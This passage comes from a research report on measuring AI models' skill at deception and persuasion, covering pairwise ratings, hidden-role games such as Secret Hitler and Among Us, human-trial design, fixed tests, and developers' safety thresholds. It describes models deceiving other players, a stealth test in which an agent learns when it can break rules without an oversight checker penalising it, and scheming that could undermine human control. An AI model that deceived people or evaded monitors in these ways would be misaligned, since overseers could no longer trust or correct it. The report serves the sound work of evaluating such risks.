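The 95% margin is then about 102 points either way. A model that appears to be 200 points better than the average player could be 98 to 302 points better, which corresponds to an expected score of 64% to 85% against that player.

When a link is made of games, it takes about 135 games between evenly matched players to reach a standard error of 30 points. For three such links to have a combined standard error of 30 points, evaluators would need about 400 games per link, or 1,200 in total. Playing 135 games directly against people would give the same precision. Direct play is therefore cheaper if a game with a person costs less than about nine times as much as a game between programs.

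When one link is much noisier than the others, it accounts for most of the total error. Gemini 4 Carbon's chess rating has a standard error of 105 points after 13 games. Two more links with standard errors of 30 points each would raise the total only to 113, so the best way to improve the estimate is to play more games against the anchors.

These figures all leave out misfit, the error when a model does better or worse against people than its results against programs predict. Playing more games doesn't reduce this error. In the Lichess example, it was nearly 600 points, more than eleven times the 52-point error from chance.

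### Comparing models with people in Secret Hitler

Some deception games also have human players with ratings. In *Evaluating Large Language Models in a Complex Hidden Role Game*, Bauer (2026) compared five open-weight models with experienced human players, using about 1,000 of the players' games on secrethitler.io. In Secret Hitler, a liberal majority faces a hidden team of fascists, one of whom is Hitler. Each round, the players elect a government that secretly draws policy cards and enacts one. The fascists win by passing six fascist policies, or by getting Hitler elected chancellor once three have passed. The liberals win by passing five liberal policies or killing Hitler.

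Each model played at least 100 five-player games against four simple programs that track how trustworthy the other players seem. The table shows how often four of the models and the human players won in each role.

| Player | Wins as Liberal | Wins as Fascist | Wins as Hitler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 41.4% | 24.1% | 79.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 41.3% | 33.3% | 84.6% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 49.7% | 48.4% | 86.2% |
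| R1 Distill 70B | 50.3% | 59.3% | 97.0% |
| Experienced people | 44.8% | 57.7% | 54.5% |

R1 Distill seems to beat the experts in every role, but Bauer cautions that the win rates aren't directly comparable. The experts played each other, mostly in seven-player games, and never played the models. Because one expert's win is another's loss, the human win rates measure the game's balance rather than the players' skill, and would stay close to 50% even if every player became much better.

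Bauer attributes the models' success as Hitler to a lucky match between their habits and the role, since Hitler's best strategy is to be agreeable until the others elect him. The models voted for proposed governments 55% to 95% of the time, compared with 53% for people. Their success also depended on their opponents, and experienced players might find so much agreement suspicious.

Bauer also had models replay a late round from human games and checked whether they voted as the human player had. Llama 3.3 70B agreed with 59.7% of votes when it had proposed a government from the same party, while a simple program following a strategy guide agreed with 86.7%. This comparison is fairer, but it measures similarity to experts, not success. Each replay started one round before the end of the game, so the experts on one side were about to lose.

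Bauer measured deception more directly by testing after each round whether an observer could identify the model's hidden role. The observer was another language model, Llama 3.3 70B, so the result measures how well the models deceived Llama. Models that reason at length did worse on this test, partly because they sometimes leaked their private reasoning into the public chat. Bauer concludes that current models are poor at sustained deception, but the study included no proprietary models, and the five it tested are well behind the leading systems of late 2026.

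Direct evidence from games between people and models is harder to interpret. Bauer's review of earlier work cites a 2024 study by Wu and colleagues in which AI systems played Werewolf worse than moderately skilled people. That result is too old to apply to current models.

Bauer's software already lets a person join a game with models, although the reported experiments didn't use this feature. Evaluators could invite rated players from the website, keep those players' ratings fixed, and calculate each model's rating in each role. This would tie the models' ratings directly to human ability, at least among people who play Secret Hitler regularly.

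### Designing a trial with people

The choice of participants determines what the result means. Testing experts shows whether anyone can reliably catch the model, and Bauer treats them as an upper bound on human skill. Novices are closer to the public, but they may lose because they don't know the rules, so they need practice games first. Paid participants may not care who wins unless their pay depends on it, as it did in the quiz experiment on persuasion described earlier. Even a very large pool can be unrepresentative, as on chess.com, where the average user is the average only of people who chose to join a chess site.

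If the only AI in a game is always the deceiver, participants can also identify it by its writing style, without noticing any lies. The model should therefore play innocent roles in some games, and people should play the deceiver in others. Games with human deceivers also provide a baseline for judging whether the model is unusually dangerous.

Whether to tell participants that they face an AI depends on the risk being studied. A fraudster would hide that a chatbot is an AI, while a company offering a commercial assistant usually wouldn't. People who know may be more suspicious, or they may trust a machine more than they would a stranger. The safest approach is to choose at random which participants are told, and to report the results for the two groups separately.

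The number of games is manageable if each needs only one person. Evaluators need about 385 independent games to estimate a success rate near 50% to within five percentage points. In a version of Mini-Mafia, one person could play the villager who decides between a truthful detective and a lying model. A seven-player game with six people would require filling 2,310 human player slots to get the same 385 results. Showing that a model fools 60% of people when human deceivers fool 50% would take nearly 400 games with the model and nearly 400 with human deceivers.

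Having the same people play repeatedly saves money but yields less information per game. If 100 people play four games each and the correlation between one person's results is 0.2, their 400 games give about as much information as 250 independent ones. Players also learn, so their first game may be the best guide to how someone would respond to an unexpected fraud.

Games make some ethical problems easier to handle, because players agree in advance that others may lie to them. Hiding that a player is an AI goes beyond that agreement, so participants should at least consent to the possibility and learn the truth afterwards. Trials that try to change real beliefs need more care, since some effects of persuasion last for months. Evaluators can use invented facts, keep any financial loss small, and correct false claims at the end. It would still be hard to justify testing the people most at risk,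 such as those with dementia or in a mental health crisis, so results from healthy volunteers may understate the danger to them.

### From a rating to a probability

Evaluators could avoid repeating a human trial for every new model by testing several models with widely spaced ratings against people, then using the results to convert other models' ratings into probabilities of beating a person. This requires at least two models, because the same rating gain may change a model's chances against people and against other models by different amounts.

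For example, a model with a deception rating of 1500 might fool 30% of participants, and one rated 1900 might fool 50%. If evaluators had tested only the weaker model and relied on the usual formula, they would have predicted 81% for the stronger one. The 400-point gap between the two models corresponds to only 147 points against people. A model rated 1700 should fool about 40%. Evaluators would need a new trial for a model rated 2300, because that rating is well above the range they tested.

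A decision-maker needs to know how likely a model is to succeed against a specified group of people, which a rank doesn't show. A model can hold first place for a year while its success rate against people rises from 10% to 60%, or fall to fifth place without becoming any less dangerous. A useful report would include, for instance, the finding that in 20-minute text games the model misled 46% of adult volunteers who didn't know it was an AI (95% interval 41% to 51%), while paid human players misled 31%. It should also describe the model's tools and the stakes. Even a low probability can matter when a model can contact many people. A fraudulent message that fools only 2% of its readers would fool 20,000 people if a million read it.

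## Do ratings track growth in these capabilities better than fixed tests?

Ratings have an advantage over fixed tests only when the opponents change. Evaluators can then add stronger detectors as the old ones become too easy to fool, and games between old and new models keep all of them on one scale. If the detectors never change, a deceiver's win rate against them is a fixed-test score, and converting it into rating points adds no information.

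Test designers can do much the same with questions, and some other measures don't need a tournament. Whether ratings track growth better therefore depends on what the alternatives measure and how soon they will stop detecting further growth.

### What current fixed tests measure

Many tests that researchers classify as deception tests measure accuracy. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) sorts existing benchmarks by what the falsehood is about, how the model misleads and whom it misleads. A large group of them covers factual accuracy, calibration and uncertainty. One of these, TruthfulQA, checks whether a model repeats common false beliefs, but passing it doesn't show whether the model can mislead anyone.

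Other tests measure willingness. *DecepEval* (2026) has 1,532 test cases from 28 professional scenarios. Each comes in a neutral version and a version that adds pressure, an incentive, an opportunity to deceive or a conflict. The test gives the relevant facts explicitly, which helps separate deception from mistakes. Across nine leading models, these additions increased deception, even in models that rarely deceived in the neutral version. Anthropic has also run scenario tests on models including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 to look for misconduct such as altering records or hiding a code change.

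Neither kind of result shows how skilfully a model deceives. A model that lies clumsily at every opportunity would rank far higher on a willingness scale than a much more capable model that seldom lies.

Models have scored close to the maximum on the Attempt to Persuade Eval, from the research organisation FAR.AI, because it measures whether a model tries to persuade, not whether it succeeds. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* reported in August 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and two other models tried almost every time on controversial and conspiratorial topics. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* later found fewer attempts by GPT and Claude models, but more by Gemini. A developer can lower this score by training a model to refuse, without making it any less persuasive.

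Tests of the ability itself are rarer. Google uses four tests of stealth (getting around oversight) and eleven of situational awareness (working out and using details of the model's own situation). In one stealth test, a customer-support agent can resolve more tickets by breaking the rules, but a separate system occasionally checks for violations and penalises them. The agent does best if it works out when it can break the rules without being penalised. Gemini 3 Pro solved one of the four stealth tests and three of the eleven situational awareness tests, according to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025).

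In November 2025, models still scored well below the maximum on these tests. *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness* uses them to rule out danger, arguing that a model that fails them is very unlikely to be able to scheme successfully. Fixed tests are good for that purpose, but four tasks allow only five possible scores, so they would reveal little about gradual growth and nothing about growth after a model had solved all four.

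Among persuasion tests, those with a language model as the listener seem closest to saturation in 2026. In the comparison by Dementaviciute and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its listener 91% of the time when it complied with a request to argue for a false claim. A listener that is harder to persuade would leave more room for improvement. The saturation of reasoning and cybersecurity tests therefore only partly supports using ratings to measure deception, where confusion between accuracy, willingness and skill is often a more immediate problem than saturation.

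Replacing a saturated test also makes progress harder to measure, because nothing puts the old and new challenges on a common scale. In Google's cybersecurity evaluations, Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hardest challenges in the old set, up from 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models, and none of the 13 in a new, more realistic set. These results show that its ability lies somewhere between the two sets, but not how much it must improve to solve one of the new challenges.

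### Effects in percentage points

The persuasion experiments with human listeners avoid that problem by measuring the change in people's opinions, minus any change in a control group. If one model moves opinion by 10 points on a 100-point scale and its successor moves it by 12, the successor was more persuasive in that setting. The test doesn't require any other model, and its result directly describes an effect on people.

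The drawback is that measurements of opinion change are noisy. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 20 points, evaluators need about 1,570 people per model for an 80% chance of detecting a two-point difference between models, and about 6,270 for a one-point difference. Evaluators also have to keep the issue and the population the same, since it is easier to change minds about an obscure policy than about a familiar one.

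Google uses a related measure in its tests for harmful manipulation. In the Gemini 3 Pro study, 610 people either talked to a chatbot or read flashcards with common arguments on the topic. The researchers instructed the chatbot to persuade people and gave it a list of manipulative techniques it could use. They measured participants' opinions before and after, and whether participants were willing to donate to a cause or sign a petition.

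Google then calculated an odds ratio, the odds of a change after talking to the model divided by the odds after reading the flashcards. Suppose 40% of the chatbot group signed a petition and 25% of the flashcard group did. The odds are 2 to 3 and 1 to 3, so the ratio is 2. On the Elo scale, doubling the odds corresponds to a gain of about 120 points. Like a rating, Google's measure has no upper limit, and the flashcards give it a fixed baseline, although the share of people who sign still can't exceed 100%.

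### Putting tests and models on one scale

Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams, extends the Rasch idea of treating questions as opponents. A common version gives each question a difficulty, d, and a slope, a:

P(correct answer) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (ability − d)))

A question with a steep slope separates weaker from stronger models sharply. *Position* (2025), a paper on theories of AI capability, warns that two models with equal accuracy can receive different ability estimates when questions differ in slope. Suppose two questions both have difficulty 0, but one has a slope of 2 and the other a slope of 0.5. A model that gets only the first right has an estimated ability of 0.86, and a model that gets only the second right has −0.86. Ordinary Bradley-Terry ratings count every win the same, so two such models would get equal ratings.

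The best-known AI scale of this kind is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI. It builds on the work of Ho and colleagues and, as *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) points out, treats whole benchmarks as the items, not single questions. *Frontier Lag* (2026) describes the current version, whose benchmarks cover coding, mathematics, agentic tasks, knowledge and writing. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and places every other model relative to them. Epoch needs two anchors to fix both the zero and the size of a point, whereas on the Elo scale a 400-point gap always means odds of 10 to 1.

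Since both choices are arbitrary, a score of 150 doesn't mean 15% more ability than a score of 130. The index can show that one model is further ahead of GPT-5 than another, but a reader can't tell from the number what either model can do.

Such an index can continue after its tests are replaced if enough models take both the old tests and the new ones. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which adjusts the price of AI services for quality, first fits a scale to ten benchmarks that connect earlier and later models and still separate the recent ones. It then holds these ten fixed while adding the rest, so that a new benchmark with few scores can't distort the comparison between years. The shared benchmarks link models across years, as overlapping generations of opponents do in ratings, and the index likewise depends on a supply of harder tests.

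### Ability measured in human time

METR's time horizons attach an outside unit, the time a human expert needs, to a scale of this kind. METR fits a curve to each model's successes and failures on tasks that are mostly in software:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time an expert needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and b sets how steeply its success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model succeeds half the time. If b is 1, the formula simplifies to h / (h + t), which is the Bradley-Terry formula with hours in place of strengths. A model with a two-hour horizon would then succeed at 67% of one-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

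*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) compares time horizons with the Lexile Framework for reading, which also tied an ability without natural units to something people can interpret. It contrasts them with Epoch's index, which gives up an outside unit such as working time to combine many more benchmarks. A manager can picture a day's work more easily than 150 index points. But the unit works only if longer tasks are generally harder for models, and the paper cites critics who question whether the idea holds outside software. The scale can also run out of tasks, as METR's warning about measurements above 16 hours shows.

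### Could deception or persuasion have such a scale?

Researchers could build a persuasion index now, but its value would depend on whether the tests measure the same thing. The eight reliable tests that Dementaviciute and colleagues ran had an average correlation with one another of only 0.25. But by the Spearman-Brown formula, the average of all eight scores would correlate at about 0.73 with the average of eight similar tests, which is adequate for broad comparisons. The same calculation gives 0.86 for the five tests of ordinary persuasion, which agreed better.

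Those figures describe all fifteen models together. The tests gave conflicting results for the five most advanced, so an index built from the tests would be almost no help in identifying which of the five was most persuasive. The index might also rise from year to year mainly because the models had become more capable overall.

An index of deception would be even harder to build. Item response theory normally assumes that a more able model does better on every test, which doesn't hold for tests of whether a model is willing to deceive. Designers would have to exclude those tests and collect ones in which the model tries its best to deceive. Many of the same models would also have to take each test.

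Time is a poor unit for measuring persuasion. A ten-hour programming task is usually harder than a one-hour task, but ten hours of conversation give a persuader more chances to succeed. A scale of increasingly skilled human persuaders is more natural. Hackenburg and colleagues already have one, from random laypeople to coached elite debaters, but their AI outperformed the elite debaters when it could write at its normal length and speed. A scale with human experts at the top would therefore already be close to saturation.

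Evaluators could measure deception by how long people take to uncover it. A model could falsify some accounts in a set of company records, and auditors could search for the errors. If half the auditors needed more than three hours, the model's "exposure time" would be three hours. The scale would have no maximum, and a company with only one hour for checking would know that this was too little. Evaluators would have to include honest records, or auditors could succeed by calling everything false. The test would also be expensive, and if most auditors never found the errors, the result would be only a minimum exposure time.

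### The instruments compared

The table gives a judgement and a reason for each instrument. The judgements assume competent evaluators and apply to deception and persuasion unless the entry names another field.

| Criterion | Pairwise rating | Fixed test | Belief change in people | Item-response index | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separation among the strongest models | Good while some opponents can still beat them | Poor near the maximum, where all scores look alike | Weak, because small differences need thousands of people | Good while some of the tests remain hard | Good until models outgrow the longest tasks |
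| Comparability over time | Good only with frozen or well-linked opponents | Good while the tasks, scoring and setup stay the same | Fair, because people and issues change | Good if enough models take both old and new tests | Good, because an hour of human work is a stable unit |
| Link to harm | Weak without games against people | Strong if the task is itself a harmful feat, otherwise weak | Strong, because it measures an effect on people | Weak, because the points have no outside meaning | Moderate, because it shows how much work a model can do but not what harm follows |
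| Resistance to leaks and to training on the test | Moderate, because there is no answer key but developers can train against known opponents | Poor if the tasks are public | Good, because new listeners have no fixed answers to learn | Moderate, because one leaked test is only part of the index | Poor if the tasks are public |
| Sensitivity to refusal | High, because a refusal usually becomes a loss | High, but evaluators can count refusals separately | High, because a model that declines persuades nobody | High, because the index inherits refusals from its tests | Low for ordinary software work, high for deceptive tasks |
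| Cost | Moderate, because it takes many games but no people | Low once the tasks exist | High, because every new model needs new participants | Low if others have already run the tests | High at first, because experts have to do every task |

Ratings do best on the first criterion, because new models keep supplying stronger opponents. The cost is also modest, at about $2,000 for the 2,054 Among Us games. But evaluators have to do extra work to make ratings comparable over time and to link them to harm, and those two criteria matter most for a claim that a danger has grown.

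Ratings and fixed tests differ less than they appear to in how well they resist training, because developers can train a model against a public, frozen pool of opponents much as they can train it on public questions.

### What successive models show

A direct test would measure several generations of models with a rating against linked opponents, a fixed test, and an experiment on people. If changes in the rating matched changes in the experiment's results more closely than changes in the fixed test score did, the rating would be the better measure of growth. The closest existing studies each do only part of this.

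The Gemini 3 Pro study compared two model generations using an automated test and an experiment with people, neither of which produced a rating. In the automated test, Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative techniques more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, both with and without instructions to persuade. In the experiment, both models did better than the flashcards on most measures, but Google found no significant difference between the models. The automated count of manipulative techniques therefore rose without a detectable rise in their effect.

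This doesn't show that models had stopped getting better at manipulation. Even with 421 people talking to each model, a true increase from 50% to 55% in the share who changed their behaviour would reach statistical significance only about 30% of the time. That increase corresponds to 35 Elo points. Games played only between models could detect a gap of that size cheaply, but they wouldn't show whether the higher-rated model was also better at manipulating people.

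The Among Us study by Golechha and Garriga-Alonso, by contrast, gives ratings by release date for models from early 2024 to spring 2025, but no measure of deception in people. Old and new models played in the same set of games, so rating inflation between years can't explain the upward trend in deception ratings. Newer models tended to win more often as impostors against the same random mixture of crews.

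The trend is limited evidence of growth. The researchers chose models that were popular in April 2025, and an older model that is still popular is probably one of the best of its time. Leaving out its weaker contemporaries would make growth look slower than it was. Several models also came from the same families, so the 18 models provide less information about change over time than 18 independent ones would. A rise over 15 months also can't show whether the growth continued into 2026.

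The study also doesn't show that a rating was necessary. Impostor win rates were far from both 0% and 100%, so a plain win rate would have shown the same growth. The rating would have had a clear advantage only if the newest impostors had started to win nearly every game and the evaluators had then brought in better crewmates.

The Mafia ratings of Engels and colleagues also don't show whether ratings track growth better than fixed tests, because their trend lines relate ratings to general ability, not release date. To predict next year's deception rating from such a line, someone would have to forecast general ability and assume the line stays straight.

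For general ability, a rating and an index can be compared more directly. They agree on the direction of progress but give very different impressions of its size. *Frontier Lag*, which examines how far the models in academic studies trail the best available, used Epoch's index and also tried Chatbot Arena ratings, with 53 models in common. Its main result had the same sign with both. *Frontier Lag* also matched a gap of 12 index points to one of 94.7 Arena points, because the two gaps fell at the same percentile among the studies. Twelve points is more than half the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 on the index, but a lead of 94.7 Arena points means winning about 63% of votes, a fairly modest preference.

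The evidence doesn't establish that ratings track growth in deception or persuasion better than fixed tests do. The argument for ratings is based on how they should behave once tests or opponents become too easy, and researchers haven't yet checked this expected behavior against measured effects on people.

### What developers use for decisions

The current version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), dated April 17, defines its thresholds in words. A model reaches the "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" in a way that could reasonably result in severe harm. Google calls this level exploratory and expects it may change substantially.

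A model reaches the deception threshold when it has enough stealth and situational awareness that Google can't rule out the model "significantly undermining human control" without further safeguards. This was a critical level in November 2025. The 2026 version makes it a "tracked" level, a new category for significant risks that may appear earlier than severe ones. Reaching it leads to periodic assessments of the remaining risk.

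Google also sets alert thresholds, which should give warning before a model reaches a critical level. These can draw on test results, expert judgement and other information. When a model crosses one, Google assesses how close it is to the critical level and decides on a response. If Google judges the risk acceptable and the critical level still distant, it may move the alert threshold. This flexibility is sensible for an imperfect test, but it means that crossing a threshold doesn't commit Google to a particular response.

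Google DeepMind (2026) describes its studies of manipulation as the foundation for testing models such as Gemini 3 Pro. Google's assessment of that model for manipulation relied mainly on an experiment with people, and concluded that the model was not near the alert threshold. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) again assesses the model against the critical level for manipulation, and treats loss of control separately.

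Other organisations test the same risks in different ways. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) assesses harmful manipulation as a dual-use capability, alongside cybersecurity and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) tests how well new models persuade other models and reports separate experiments on strategic deception. The UK AI Security Institute has studied persuasion in large experiments with people.

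None of the thresholds in Google's framework is a rating, and OpenAI's cybersecurity threshold describes something a model must be able to do. Google could still use ratings for its alert thresholds, because its framework doesn't specify which test results those thresholds are based on.

### What a threshold in rating points would need

Suppose a developer promised not to release any model with a deception rating above 1800, on a scale where the average of all models is 1500. The promise would be easy to evade, even by accident. If five new models averaging 1800 joined ten averaging 1500, the overall average would rise to 1600, and resetting it to 1500 would lower every rating by 100 points. A model rated 1850 would drop to 1750 and become eligible for release, although its behaviour hadn't changed. Using a frozen pool of models with fixed ratings prevents this.

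To justify choosing 1800, the developer would need to rate human deceivers and human detectors on the same scale as the models. In Google's threat model, severe harm from a scheming model would require stealth at the level of the best humans, and games among models alone can't show which rating matches that level.

With results from a human trial, the developer could choose a success rate that it considers unacceptable and find the matching rating. In the earlier example, a model that fools 40% of people has a rating of 1700. The alert threshold should be lower, to allow for growth between assessments and error in the rating. If models typically gain 100 points between assessments and the margin of error is 60 points, subtracting both gives a threshold of 1540. A model that crossed it would go into a new human trial, and the developer would base the release decision on the result.
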